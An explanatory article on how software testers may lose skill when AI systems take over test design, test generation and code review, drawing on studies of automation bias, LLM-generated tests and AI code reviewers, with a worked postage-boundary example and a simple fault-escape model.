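# Deskilling of software testers when AI takes over testing and verification

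## What testers do and what deskilling means

Software testing is the practice of examining a program to find its faults and judge whether it is fit to use. Testers mostly run the program on chosen inputs and compare the output with what it should have been, though they also read code and documents without running anything. In the last few years, software companies have begun handing parts of this work to AI systems, chiefly large language models, which learn from huge quantities of text and code and generate more of both on request. These systems now write tests, review code, repair broken tests and fix some running software without human help. They work fast but make mistakes that somebody has to catch. Deskilling is a person's loss of a skill because a machine now does the work that kept it in practice. The concern is that testers who hand over the work will lose the skill they need to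 catch the machine's mistakes, or that new testers will never acquire it.

Much of the trade's vocabulary comes from the International Software Testing Qualifications Board (ISTQB), whose syllabuses set the content of testers' exams. In ISTQB's *CTFL Syllabus v4.0.1* (2024), the basis for the entry-level certificate, a person makes an error, the error leaves a fault in the software (called a "defect" in the syllabus and usually a "bug" elsewhere), and the fault may cause a failure when that code runs. Some faults cause a failure every time, some only in unusual circumstances, and some never do. Verification means checking that software does what its specification says, whether by testing, review or mathematical proof. Validation means checking that the software meets its users' needs, which a program can fail to do even when it matches its specification perfectly. Testing can show that faults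 are present but never that none remain, so at some point a person has to decide that enough testing has been done.

### From requirements to release

A tester starts by reading the requirements, the documents that set out what the software should do, and working out what needs checking. This alone turns up faults, since requirements contradict one another, leave cases out or use words that people interpret differently.

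The tester then guesses where the faults lie. Nobody can try every input except in trivial programs, and faults tend to cluster in a few components, so where the tester looks matters a great deal. One technique, which ISTQB calls "error guessing", draws on how the program has behaved in the past, what mistakes its developers tend to make and what went wrong in similar products, and little of this is visible in the code.

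Testers can choose inputs methodically. Boundary value analysis, a standard technique, places inputs at the edges of a rule. For example, if something changes at 50, the tester tries 50 and the values next to it. The tester must also decide what the right answer is for each input. The test oracle is whatever determines whether an observed result is right. It is often an expected value written into the test, but it can also be a person looking at the screen who knows what should be there.

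Running the tests was the first step that machines took over, long before language models. Self-healing tests extend that automation to upkeep by repairing themselves when a change in the software breaks them. When a test fails, someone has to find out whether the cause is a fault in the software, a fault in the test, or something missing from the machine it ran on. If the software is at fault, finding and removing the cause is debugging, which ISTQB treats as separate from testing. Finally, the results feed into the decision to ship, a judgement about risk that depends on what the tests left out and how much harm an undiscovered fault could do.

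Testers use AI tools most in the middle of this sequence. Of the 15 testers interviewed for *Software Testing with Large Language Models* (2025), eight used a language model to create test cases and scenarios and five to help run tests, but only two to validate test cases and one to analyse logs (a program's records of what it did). *Generative AI in Software Testing* (Dasanayake, Mohanani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 64 practitioners, 34 of whom had at least experimented with such tools in testing. These users described generating test cases and test data, debugging, analysing failures and writing documentation, all within an existing process that people ran. Three quarters of all respondents agreed at least somewhat that generated results are hard to evaluate or trust. Both samples are small, and the figures probably understate what testers delegate now because the survey answers date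 from May and June 2025.

Tools differ in how much of a tester's work they take over, as well as which parts. Schieferdecker (2025), in *Navigating the growing field of research on AI for software testing*, uses a five-level scale, from no AI support, through tools that offer options or make a selection for a person to act on, to partial and then full automation. Test agents are near the top of that scale. They are AI systems that create, choose, run or update tests with some autonomy. Enoiu (2026), in *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, points out that a model can already generate output for almost every step a tester takes, including the goal of a test, the reason for it and a recommendation on whether the set of tests is adequate.

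Some steps remain with people because someone has to vouch for the result, not because AI can't do them. A person still has to know what the customer wanted when it isn't documented, check that the expected results are right, and answer for the release. Enoiu describes this as a shift from designing tests to supervising the systems that design them, and lists a dozen ways a supervisor can trust those systems too much. The list is a proposal and has not yet been supported by case studies.

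### A fault at exactly 50

An example shows why determining the expected result deserves attention. Suppose a shop charges €5 postage on orders under €50 and ships all others free. The programmer writes the condition for free postage as `total > 50` (more than 50) instead of `total >= 50` (50 or more). The two versions differ only for orders of exactly €50.

A tester who works from the rule tries orders of 49, 50 and 51 and writes down the postage each should be charged. A tool that works from the code may try the same three orders, but it takes its expected values from what the code does.

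| Order total | Postage under the rule | Postage the program charges | Test written from the rule | Test generated from the code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €49 | €5 | €5 | expected €5: passes | expected €5: passes |
| €50 | €0 | €5 | expected €0: **fails** | expected €5: **passes** |
| €51 | €0 | €0 | expected €0: passes | expected €0: passes |

The inputs are identical. Only the oracle differs, and only the oracle taken from the rule exposes the fault.

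The usual measures of test quality do not help here. Code coverage is the share of a program's code that runs during its tests, regardless of whether the results are right. The generated tests reach 100% because they exercise both outcomes of the condition, free and charged. Two less thorough tests, at €20 and €80, would also reach 100% without checking any values near the boundary.

Mutation testing is stricter than coverage. A tool plants a small artificial fault in the code, such as a changed comparison sign, and reruns the tests to see whether any fail. The lazy pair at €20 and €80 would still pass after a change from `>` to `>=`, which reveals a gap that coverage misses. The generated test at €50 does fail after that change. The tool counts this as a success because it treats the existing program as the standard, even though `>=` is the correct code here.

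The damage comes later, because teams keep their tests and rerun them after every change to check that nothing has stopped working. These are called regression tests. Months on, a customer complains about paying postage on a €50 order, and a developer corrects the sign. The generated test now fails, which looks exactly as if the correction had broken something. A developer who does not know the postage rule may well put the fault back.

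Charoosaei, Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing*, tried to count fault-enforcing tests, which pass on faulty code and fail on the correct version. They planted small faults in 145 past changes to three open-source Python libraries and kept only the faults that the projects' own tests missed and some other test could catch. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, then wrote tests for the faulty code without access to the correct version. Depending on the library, 8.4% to 16.9% of the tests enforced the fault and 2.4% to 4.8% revealed it. Most of the others behaved the same way on both versions. The share of revealing tests would be lower in ordinary use, because an ordinary generator discards any test that fails on the code it is given, and the researchers deliberately kept those tests. When they carried the faults through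 each project's later history, 83% to 91% of the fault-enforcing tests still accepted their fault at the end.

These percentages describe a bad case. Every program in the experiment started with a fault, the faults were mechanical edits, and the set-up assumed that the developer accepts generated tests without checking them. When the code is correct, a test that copies its behaviour is harmless and often useful.

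Language models did not create this problem. Older generators such as EvoSuite also copied their expected values from the program. *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024), an experiment on 24 Java projects, found that language models mainly did the same, though their oracles had more potential to detect faults than EvoSuite's. The problem depends on where the expected value comes from. *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions* (Ma and Nasir U., 2026) reports a pilot on ten real bugs in which five models received a business requirement in plain language and no code. The resulting oracles agreed more closely with the requirement than with the program. This does not show that models could prevent the postage fault on their own, because the researchers, who already knew the right answer, had done the tester's first step by writing each requirement by hand from the difference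 between the faulty and the corrected code.

### Three ways to miss the fault

Three testers could all let the postage fault through for different reasons. The first has been deskilled. After checking boundaries by habit for ten years, this tester left test design to a tool for two and, with the tool now switched off, no longer thinks of trying 50. The second joined the company after the tool arrived and never learned to try 50. This tester has lost no skill, but failed to acquire it. *Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) notes that writers on medicine call this "never-skilling". The third shows automation bias, which means accepting a machine's wrong output, or missing what it fails to flag, while using it. This tester would spot the fault at once working on paper without the tool, but approves the generated test because it passed and looked sensible.

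The three may well be connected. *AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, argues that repeated automation bias drives deskilling, since each act of delegation can be reasonable while together they wear the skill away. To test this causal claim, researchers have to measure automation bias and deskilling separately.

Showing that deskilling has occurred requires measuring how well people do a task without the AI, before and after a period of using it. It also requires a comparison group that never had the AI, because otherwise the effects of other changes over the same period could be mistaken for lost skill. The best-known clinical study, which followed doctors performing colonoscopies, has been criticized on these grounds. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), the patients examined before and after the AI was introduced differed in ways that affect how much a doctor finds.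 No published study appears to have measured working software testers in this way.

Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, give the comparison a formal definition, which they call the skilling effect. In words:

*skilling effect = unaided result after a period with AI − unaided result of people who never had AI*

Both results refer to the same moment, and a negative value suggests deskilling. But the value can mislead when the people in the study are still learning. Suppose everyone starts by finding 60 of 100 faults. Six months later, the group without AI finds 70 and the group that had AI still finds 60. The skilling effect is −10, although nobody has lost any skill. The score from before the AI arrived is needed to distinguish lost skill from skill that never developed. Wang and Baiocchi themselves consider how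 to measure deskilling rigorously an open question.

To detect failure to acquire skill, researchers train newcomers with and without AI and then test all of them without it. Despite its title, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) is a study of this kind, because its participants were learners and it judged them by an unaided test at the end. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) used a similar design with logic puzzles, offering AI only in the second of three phases. In the last phase, participants who had asked for AI solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Unaided performance rose substantially between the first phase and the last, so the difference looks more like slower learning than loss of skill. AI may not have slowed learning either, because participants chose whether to ask for help, and those who asked may have been weaker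 at puzzles from the start.

Measuring automation bias requires a trial in which the researcher knows the AI is wrong. For the postage rule, the researcher would give one group of testers the generated test at €50 and count how many approve it, while a comparable group checks the same program without any tool. If only the unaided group finds the fault, the tool has made testers miss something they were able to see.

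This is also why worse results while using a tool do not show deskilling. Wang and Baiocchi split the overall effect of a tool into an immediate effect, from first using it, and a habituation effect, from getting used to it. In an invented example, testers who have never had the tool find 60 faults out of 100. When they first use it they find 70, but after six months they have grown careless and find 55. The immediate effect is +10 and the habituation effect is −15, so they find 5 fewer faults than they did with no tool. If they find 60 again once the tool is switched off, the skilling effect is zero and their skill is intact. A company in that position should change how its testers use the tool rather than retrain them in test design.

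The opposite error is also possible. Testers who find 85 faults with the tool but only 45 without it look successful as long as the tool works. In the puzzle study, people's scores with AI systematically overestimated how well they did afterwards on their own.

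## Theories of why skill fades or survives under automation

The argument that automation erodes the skill it depends on is much older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, made it about industrial plants where computers had taken over routine control and human operators supervised them. In her account, designers regard operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. That leaves operators to check that the automatic control works and take over when it doesn't.

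Operators who take over from automation need skills they no longer practise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. After long monitoring, the experienced operator may control the plant like a beginner, and will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault or from clumsy control. Operators usually have to take over because something has already gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual.

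Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge compares an operator's unused knowledge to a school subject they haven't thought about since the exam. She also argues that this knowledge develops only through use, with feedback on what worked, so classroom teaching can't replace practice. In 1983 many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that the plants depended on these operators' skills, which later generations would never acquire.

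Bainbridge thinks it is close to impossible for people to monitor an automated system well. After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't pay useful attention to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can detect problems, but then someone has to notice when the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because they can copy down readings without taking them in. A deeper problem is that the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, so it is unclear on what grounds the operator could overrule it.

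She concludes that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggests, among other remedies, that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or use a simulator where that is impractical. Since nobody can simulate an unknown fault, the training should teach general strategies rather than set responses. She also argues that machines should fail obviously, and that a machine whose decisions people have to check should work by methods and at a speed they can follow, even when that is less efficient.

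Much of this applies to testers. Someone who stops choosing inputs and working out expected results loses practice at both, and the cases left to them are likely to be the difficult ones. But plant operators may have only minutes or seconds to react, while a tester who distrusts a generated test can usually stop and think, and doesn't have to keep pace with the machine to check it. Bainbridge considers people impressive problem solvers when they aren't short of time. A tester needs only the postage rule and a moment's attention to reject the generated test that charges postage on a €50 order, but it is difficult to give the same attention to four hundred tests in a day.

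### Lost attention and lost skill

Bainbridge's main remedy for fading skill is practice, but practice does much less to keep people attentive. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency, which means checking an automated system too little, occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for people's attention. They found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias, which affected teams as well as individuals.

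If this holds for testing, a company can't solve the problem by telling its testers to be careful, and a second reviewer may not solve it either. A tester who reviews generated tests while investigating failures and preparing a release has the kind of competing tasks that produce complacency. But the review covers automated systems and decision aids in general, so it doesn't show how strong the effect is in test review.

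In *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024) treat these effects as separate from deskilling and argue that AI is likely to erode skill faster than earlier automation did. They reason that mainly mental skills fade faster with disuse than mainly physical ones, and that AI assistants take over more of the thinking than systems such as autopilots do.

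Experts may also not notice that their skills are fading. People who give up a task altogether know they are out of practice. But a surgeon with an AI assistant keeps operating successfully, so nothing prompts the surgeon to ask how the operation would go without it. A tester who approves generated tests every day is in a similar position.

Learners may believe they are considering every possibility when they are considering only those the assistant offered. This is a serious mistake for a tester, since much of the job is thinking of cases that nobody listed. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes another risk, "mis-skilling", which means learning something wrong from a machine's errors. A new tester who has mostly seen generated tests might conclude that the right expected value is whatever the program returns.

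Macnamara and colleagues' account is theoretical, and in 2024 they knew of no research on how AI assistants affect their users' skill. Direct evidence is still scarce, even in medicine, where researchers have looked for it most. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence in only one medical study.

The theory's weakest point, when applied to testing, is what counts as disuse. A tester who compares each generated test with the requirement still has to work out the expected result, which gives some practice. One who glances at the test and approves it gets almost none. The theory therefore predicts very different outcomes for these two testers, even though they use the same tool and would both describe their job as reviewing AI-generated tests. Macnamara and colleagues also accept that losing skill would matter little in a field where AI became nearly perfect in nearly all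 circumstances.

### Supervising test agents

Enoiu applies these concerns to test agents. In *Test Agents*, Enoiu and Frasheri (2019) had earlier imagined tests that determine for themselves when to run, how to update their purpose and when to interact with one another. An engineer can inspect an ordinary generated test as fixed code, but an agent can still pass a subtask to another agent after inspection, rewrite itself when the software changes and then summarise its own work.

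Enoiu argues that over-reliance on such agents is a problem of both control and assurance. Engineers lose control when they give up decisions about what to test and how, and they may no longer understand why an agent acted or when to challenge it. Assurance is weakened when engineers accept an agent's output without scrutiny, because the company then relies on unexamined test results as evidence that its software is fit to release. In regulated industries, that evidence may form part of a formal safety case.

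The two can come apart. An engineer might choose every test goal personally and still accept worthless evidence that the software meets it.

Enoiu's twelve modes of over-reliance follow the steps of a tester's work. Oracle over-reliance means accepting a weakly supported expected result that was generated, such as €5 postage on a €50 order. Evidence over-reliance means treating logs or coverage figures as sufficient without asking whether they are relevant to the question. In the postage example, 100% coverage did not show whether the rule was right.

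Regeneration over-reliance occurs when an agent rewrites its tests after a change and the engineer assumes the new ones are at least as good. Suppose the old suite contained a test at €50 that somebody added after a customer complaint. If the agent replaces it with one at €60, every test still passes, but the shop is no longer protected against the fault that led to the complaint.

Escalation over-reliance means assuming that the agent will ask for help when it needs it. As with Bainbridge's broken alarm, the lack of a signal can be misleading, because an agent that doesn't recognise its own difficulty sends no request and so looks the same as one that has no difficulty. Delegation over-reliance means trusting that another agent handled a subtask correctly. The other seven modes concern the test's goal, strategy, claim, reason, overall argument, execution summary and upkeep.

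Several modes can combine. Enoiu imagines an industrial control system whose requirements have just changed. Agent A regenerates the boundary tests and asks agent B to check how the inputs interact. B reports no failures, but it has covered only single interactions. Agent C flags an important interaction that remains untested, but an engineer who reads only the summary would not see this.

Enoiu's list still lacks case studies. For these, he proposes using software with known, naturally occurring faults and measuring how often engineers accept incorrect claims, challenge outputs, inspect evidence and override the agent. These measures would test his account of over-reliance well, but they would not detect deskilling because they all record what people do while the agent is running.

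### Making each test state its case

*Test Design and Review Argumentation in AI-Assisted Test Generation* (Enoiu and Feldt, 2026) proposes, as a remedy, that every test carry a short argument that a reviewer can inspect. The argument gives the test's goal, the claim it should demonstrate, the reason it is needed and the evidence for all of this.

The main example comes from software that shuts down a nuclear reactor when a reading leaves its safe range. The test feeds in a reading of −56 with no fault signals and passes if the software triggers a shutdown.

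| Part of the argument | What it states for the reactor test |
|---|---|
| Goal | Check that the requirement is satisfied and find faults at boundaries |
| Claim | The controller triggers a shutdown when the temperature is below the threshold |
| Reason | The lower threshold is critical to safety, so a test should exercise it at the boundary |
| Evidence | The requirement's reference number, the specified input and output, and the execution logs |

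The argument shows a reviewer where to look but omits the threshold, so the reviewer has to open the requirement to tell whether −56 is at the boundary.

In a second example, the test sets two fault signals at once, near the edge of the safe range, where the specification doesn't say how they should interact. Without an explanation, the combination would look arbitrary. The stated reason is that a related project had trouble with simultaneous faults, and the evidence includes that project's defect history. Experienced testers carry this kind of knowledge in their heads, and writing it down could help pass it on.

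The same format could expose the postage fault. The generated test would have to state that a €50 order should cost €5 to ship, and a reviewer who looked up the postage rule would see the contradiction. But if the only evidence is the code and a passing log, the argument will be coherent but wrong. Enoiu and Feldt warn that AI often produces plausible but unsupported rationales, and they have not evaluated how well their template works on the output of AI assistants. One of Enoiu's twelve modes is accepting a coherent argument without challenging it, so the template gives people another argument they could trust too much.

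Whether it would protect skill probably depends on who fills it in, and Enoiu and Feldt allow either the engineer or the AI to do so. Engineers who write down the goal and the reason practise deciding what needs testing and why, whereas they practise reading if the AI writes them.

### The case that automation raises skill

Some researchers predicted the opposite, that machines would take the dull parts of a job and leave people with more demanding work. Crowston and Bolici, in *Deskilling and upskilling with generative AI systems*, review both predictions and recount a case Zuboff described in 1988, in which automation at a paper mill let production workers control more than the single functions they had handled before. The jobs came to require more skill, and the workers took on some of their managers' functions. In 1984, Attewell and Rule reported both deskilling and upgrading and found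 it difficult to tell which predominated.

The paper mill is a counterexample to the idea that automation always leaves a worse job. It doesn't refute Bainbridge, though, because her concern is partly a different one. Crowston and Bolici use "deskilling" to mean that the work left for people needs less skill than the original job did, while Bainbridge is worried about what the person can still do. She describes a job that demands more skill while the person who holds it gets less practice.

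Crowston and Bolici also suggest when each outcome is likely. If a system comes with ready-made prompts and its output is easy to judge and needs little editing, experts have few chances to use their skill, and novices catch up with them. They cite a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 14% overall and by 34% among novice and low-skilled workers. Where people must write their own prompts and assess and edit the results, expertise should matter more. In another study they cite, an AI telephone system screened potential credit card customers before human agents tried to sell to them. The best agents were 2.8 times more likely to make a sale than the worst, apparently because they wrote better scripts and could answer questions that their training hadn't covered.

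Crowston and Bolici count the credit card case as upskilling. The case shows that skill was worth more once the routine calls were gone, but not that anyone became more skilled.

Test generation is hard to place in this scheme. It resembles the systems that let novices catch up, because a tool can quickly produce a suite of passing tests that seem to need no editing. But the tests are harder to judge than they seem, because novices and experts alike can see that the test at €50 passes, while only someone who knows the rule will see that it shouldn't.

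The optimistic argument is that testers will move up to specification and risk, deciding what the software should do and which failures would do the most harm, while machines write the tests. This is plausible, since somebody has to be accountable for the release. *Addressing Deskilling as a Result of Human-AI Augmentation in the Workplace* reports similar advice from the chief AI officer of a Canadian university, one of eight people Huseynova interviewed, none of them a tester. The officer would tell staff to "save your brain cells for the really hard cases" and let AI handle the easy ones.

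Bainbridge objects that people learn to handle hard cases by handling easy ones. Much of the knowledge behind error guessing, for instance, comes from designing tests and investigating failures. Experienced testers could take this knowledge with them if they moved up to higher-level work, but it is much less clear where their successors would get it. The optimists need another way to teach it, such as regular test design without the tool, or a system that shows newcomers the failures and makes them work out the causes.

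### How many faults would escape

Software could improve even if testers lose skill, because the tool might find more faults than the testers stop finding. A simple model with invented figures shows when this happens. Suppose a program has 100 faults and a tester working alone finds 60, so 40 escape.

If a program has 100 faults and a tester working alone finds 60% of them, 40 escape. A tool that finds 70 leaves 30 for the tester. If the misses are independent, meaning the tester is as likely to find a fault the tool missed as any other, the tester finds 18 of those and 12 escape. If years of relying on the tool then halve the tester's rate to 30%, the tester finds only 9 and 21 escape. That is worse than the 12 that escaped before the tester's skill faded, but still much better than the 40 that escaped without the tool.

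As long as the tool does find 70 faults, a tester who found none would let only the other 30 escape. Deskilling can't make the result worse than it was before the tool unless the tool finds far fewer faults than the company thinks.

That could happen if the tool is blind to some kinds of fault. Let *q* be the share of faults that the tool can never see, and suppose it still finds 70% of the others. The deskilled tester lets through 70% of whatever the tool leaves, so out of 100 faults:

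*escapes = 100 × [(1 − q) × 0.3 × 0.7 + q × 0.7] = 21 + 49q*

This passes 40 when *q* is about 39%. If the tester's rate had stayed at 60%, the same calculation would give 12 + 28*q*, which never exceeds 40.

| Share of faults invisible to the tool | Escapes if the tester still finds 60% | Escapes if the tester finds only 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | 21 |
| 20% | 18 | 31 |
| 39% | 23 | 40 |
| 60% | 29 | 50 |
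| 100% | 40 | 70 |

In this model, even a useless tool does no harm if the tester is fully skilled, but a company with a deskilled tester depends on the tool being good. The bottom row also describes what happens when the tool is out of service, if the tester's lower rate comes from lost skill and not from complacency.

The model likely overstates how many faults the tester and tool catch together, because the faults that a tool misses are probably harder than average and people may miss them too. Suppose the tester's original 60 were 50 out of 70 easy faults and 10 out of 30 hard ones, and the tool finds exactly the easy ones. Then 20 faults escape rather than 12, even with the tester's skill intact. If the tester's rate on the hard faults halves, 25 escape. The model also counts every fault equally, although one that loses customers' money matters more than a misaligned button.

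### When one AI writes both the code and the tests

The lack of independence is more serious when the same AI writes both the program and its tests. Suppose the shop's requirement reads "free postage from €50", and the model interprets "from" as "above" and writes `total > 50` in the code. It may well repeat that interpretation when asked for tests, and write one that requires €5 postage on a €50 order. The code would then pass the test because both contain the same mistake, and it would also pass further tests based on the same reading.

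In the model, such faults belong to *q*, so *q* depends on who wrote the code as well as on the tool. If a human programmer had understood the rule but mistyped the sign, an AI working from the requirement could have caught the slip, but it is much less likely to catch its own misreading. A company that measured its tool on faults made by people could therefore badly overestimate how well the tool checks its own code.

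Keeping the code away from the AI that writes the tests prevents it from copying the program's behaviour, as in Ma and Nasir U.'s pilot, but the code and tests can still reflect the same misreading. Using a different model for the tests should help more, though models trained on similar text may misread the same ambiguous sentence.

The tester may also lose some independence. An experienced tester's sense of where faults lie comes largely from mistakes people make, so it may fit AI-written code less well. Germenis describes a similar problem in medicine, where doctors keep their skills but the disease categories they learned change. If the AI gives a persuasive explanation with each test, the tester is most likely to be misled where the AI is wrong.

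To include this effect in the model, suppose the deskilled tester still finds 30% of ordinary faults but only 10% of those invisible to the tool, because the explanations are convincing. Escapes become 21 + 69*q*, and the company is worse off with the tool than without it once *q* passes about 28%, instead of 39%.

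## What AI test generation and code review find and miss

When testers lose skill, the harm to their company depends on what its tools miss. In studies, tools that generate tests, review code and prove programs correct caught anywhere from almost none to about four fifths of faults, depending heavily on what they were given to work from.

### How a model generates tests

An AI test generator gives a language model the code and any existing tests, prompts it for many new tests, and runs them. It discards tests that don't compile, that fail, or that pass on one run and fail on the next. It keeps a remaining test only if it runs code that no earlier test ran or catches a planted fault that every earlier test missed.

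Meta has a system of this kind called ACH. Foster, Harper and colleagues (2025), in *Mutation-Guided LLM-based Test Generation at Meta*, report how it performed on Meta's Android code in late 2024. ACH starts from a concern described in ordinary language, in this case privacy. A model rewrites a class (a unit of code) to include a privacy bug similar to one Meta's developers had found before. If the existing tests still pass on the damaged version, they have a gap. ACH uses a second prompt to check whether the two versions behave differently, and a third to generate a test that passes on the original and fails on the damaged one.

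The model often failed to plant a bug. A quarter of the 9,095 supposedly damaged versions that got past the existing tests were identical to the original. In others, the model had only added a comment saying there was a bug, and these comments caused errors when a model checked whether the versions differed from the original. Removing the comments largely solved that problem.

ACH produced 571 tests from 10,795 classes. Nearly half of them (277) ran only lines that the existing tests already ran, so a generator that selected for added line coverage would have discarded them.

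Engineers on two of Meta's messaging apps reviewed 191 of the tests and accepted 140, or 73%. The Messenger team accepted 90 of 100 and the WhatsApp team 50 of 91. Foster and colleagues think team culture may explain the difference. The engineers judged only 36% of the tests to be possibly or definitely relevant to privacy, but still accepted many of the others because these tests covered an awkward case or untested code.

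The acceptance rate shows that engineers found the tests worth keeping, but it doesn't measure how many real faults the tests caught. ACH's tests could not have exposed any faults in the existing code, because ACH keeps only tests that pass on it. The prompt also describes the original class to the model as correct. ACH therefore protects a program against future mistakes, but it would keep a test that expects postage on a €50 order if the existing code wrongly charges it.

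### Tests that should fail

Meta has since tried reversing the filter. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a search for tests that pass on the code before a programmer's change and fail after it. Such a failure shows only that the change altered some behaviour, which programmers often do on purpose, so the difficulty is telling which alterations were unintended.

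The better of their two methods has a model infer the programmer's intent from the code and the title and summary of the change. The model lists ways the attempt could go wrong, plants those faults in the old code and writes tests that catch them. The system then runs these tests on the real change. At least one test failed for 7.9% of the changes the method handled, compared with 1.6% for tests that ACH generated without seeing the change.

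Most of the failures were false alarms. Becker and colleagues used fixed rules and a panel of language models to filter these out, which cut human review by about 70%. In September and October 2025 they contacted 41 engineers about the most suspicious cases, after a person had decided that each message was worth sending. Eight engineers confirmed a real bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. About four out of five messages were false alarms.

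Engineers dismissed the false alarms within minutes because they only had to read a description of what had changed, rather than a test, and say whether they expected it. For instance, a condition used to be true and was now false. The tool had chosen the input and found the difference, but the engineer still had to be the oracle. An engineer who no longer remembers what the program is supposed to do could dismiss a real bug just as quickly, and the study would have counted it as a false alarm.

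The method also needs an earlier version that behaved correctly. If a feature has been wrong from the start, the old and new versions behave the same way and no test fails. Becker and colleagues didn't count the bugs the method missed, so the eight confirmed cases don't give a detection rate.

### Twenty bugs against five

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (Vathana, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-generated tests with human-written ones on 29 known bugs from the history of open-source Python projects. A test counted as catching a bug if it failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one. Tests from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 20 of the 29 bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught five.

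But the model had access to a description of the bug and to the patch, the exact lines that somebody changed to fix it. People had written the existing tests before the bug or without reference to it. Vathana and colleagues describe the generated tests as aimed at a known fault and the human ones as general-purpose, and they expect the advantage to disappear when the model has no information about the bug.

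The sample probably also puts the human tests at a disadvantage, because bugs tend to enter a project's history by getting past the tests it had at the time. The patch showed the model where the fault was, and guessing that is much of a tester's job. A fair comparison would give a human tester the same patch, or give the model only the code as it stood before anyone noticed the problem. Without either, the result is weak evidence about whether AI is better than people at finding unknown faults.

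The study does support using a model more narrowly, to write a test for a bug that a developer has just fixed. A model can often write one that will catch the bug if it returns, although the model in the study failed to do so for nine bugs even with help.

The study also shows that coverage reveals little about test quality. Across all 52 programming tasks, 23 of which involved no historical bug, the generated tests ran 88.5% of the lines and the human tests 84.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. A manager who looked only at coverage would have judged the two sets to be about equally good. The generated tests were also three times as long, averaging 31 lines, so reviewers would have more to read.

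### When AI writes the code as well

Results are much worse when models write both the program and its tests, and nobody tells them where the fault is. For *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues had five models write 233,300 short Python programs for standard exercises. Half of the programs came from deliberately vague or defective instructions. The researchers identified 73,785 faulty programs by comparing each program's behaviour with a reference solution.

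They then separated triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if its input makes the program behave wrongly, and detects it if the test also reports the behaviour as wrong. A test that places a €50 order and expects the incorrect €5 postage triggers the fault without detecting it.

Hamidi and colleagues removed any fault that more than a quarter of their tests triggered, so that they could concentrate on difficult ones. They kept only the hardest of the remaining faults for each exercise and model, which left 6,066. They then assembled suites of generated tests that scored as well as possible on coverage or mutation testing. These suites triggered roughly a third of the faults but detected 1% to 2% of them.

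To make the task much easier, the researchers next gave the models inputs already known to trigger a fault, hid the faulty code and asked for the expected result from the exercise description alone. Detection rose from 1% to 28.6% in the best of 20 combinations of model and exercise set, but stayed below 12% in 17 of them.

Oddly, detection rose only for suites chosen by mutation testing and didn't change for those chosen by coverage. Hamidi and colleagues say this is because the inputs stayed the same. That would explain unchanged coverage, but detection depends on the expected results, which the models had rewritten, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

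The study's finding that generated tests catch at most 30% of faults applies only to the hardest faults, so it can't be extended to all faults in AI-written code. The programs were also short exercises, and the models were mostly small, cheap ones. The study excluded programs that failed over a quarter of the tests, which made up more than half of the faulty programs. But a fault that is easy to trigger can still be hard to detect, because a test that copies its expected answer from the faulty program will pass even when it triggers the fault.

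These results look worse than those of the pilot in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, probably because the pilot's researchers wrote each requirement to settle the case in question. An ordinary description often doesn't mention that case, so someone has to know the answer or ask.

### How many bugs AI reviewers find

Many companies have a second programmer review each change before merging it into the shared code. AI agents increasingly do this review too. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) ask whether a company could let AI both write and review its code with little or no human supervision. Their benchmark, CRBugBench, measures how often an AI reviewer identifies a bug that people have confirmed.

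The benchmark contains 1,000 tasks from 98 open-source projects and 800 from two very large private code collections at one company. In half of the open-source tasks, a human reviewer caught the bug before the change was merged, and in the other half people found it only afterwards. The agent receives the proposed change and the project as it stood at the time, without being told that there is a bug. It lists its comments in order of severity, and a panel of three language models judges whether any of the top five identifies the known bug.

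The table gives results for the open-source tasks. The last two columns average both kinds of task.

| Model | Top five name a bug that humans caught before merging | Top five name a bug found after merging | First comment names the bug | Comments per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.1% | 36.4% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% | 39% | 2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% | 42% | 6.3 |
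| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% | 37% | 3.1 |

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 named 71.9% of the bugs, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 five months earlier. Each review took about ten minutes and cost $2.97. The improvement was largest on the bugs that human reviewers had missed, so any list of what AI reviewers can't do is likely to soon be out of date.

Some of the gain, though, comes from Opus 5 making nearly three times as many comments as Opus 4.6, which on average filled fewer than half of the five places on its list. If only the first comment counts, the improvement is from 36% to 42%.

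Nobody knows how many of the extra comments were right, because CRBugBench measures only recall, the share of known bugs that the agent names. Each task has one known bug and Opus 5 writes six comments, so most of them concern something else. Someone has to read them all to find out whether they describe other real bugs, matters of taste or false alarms.

Recall on known bugs also leaves out bugs that nobody has found. Opus 5 did worse on bugs that reviewers had missed than on those they had caught. It would probably do worse still on bugs that everyone has missed, but this can't be checked because those bugs are unknown.

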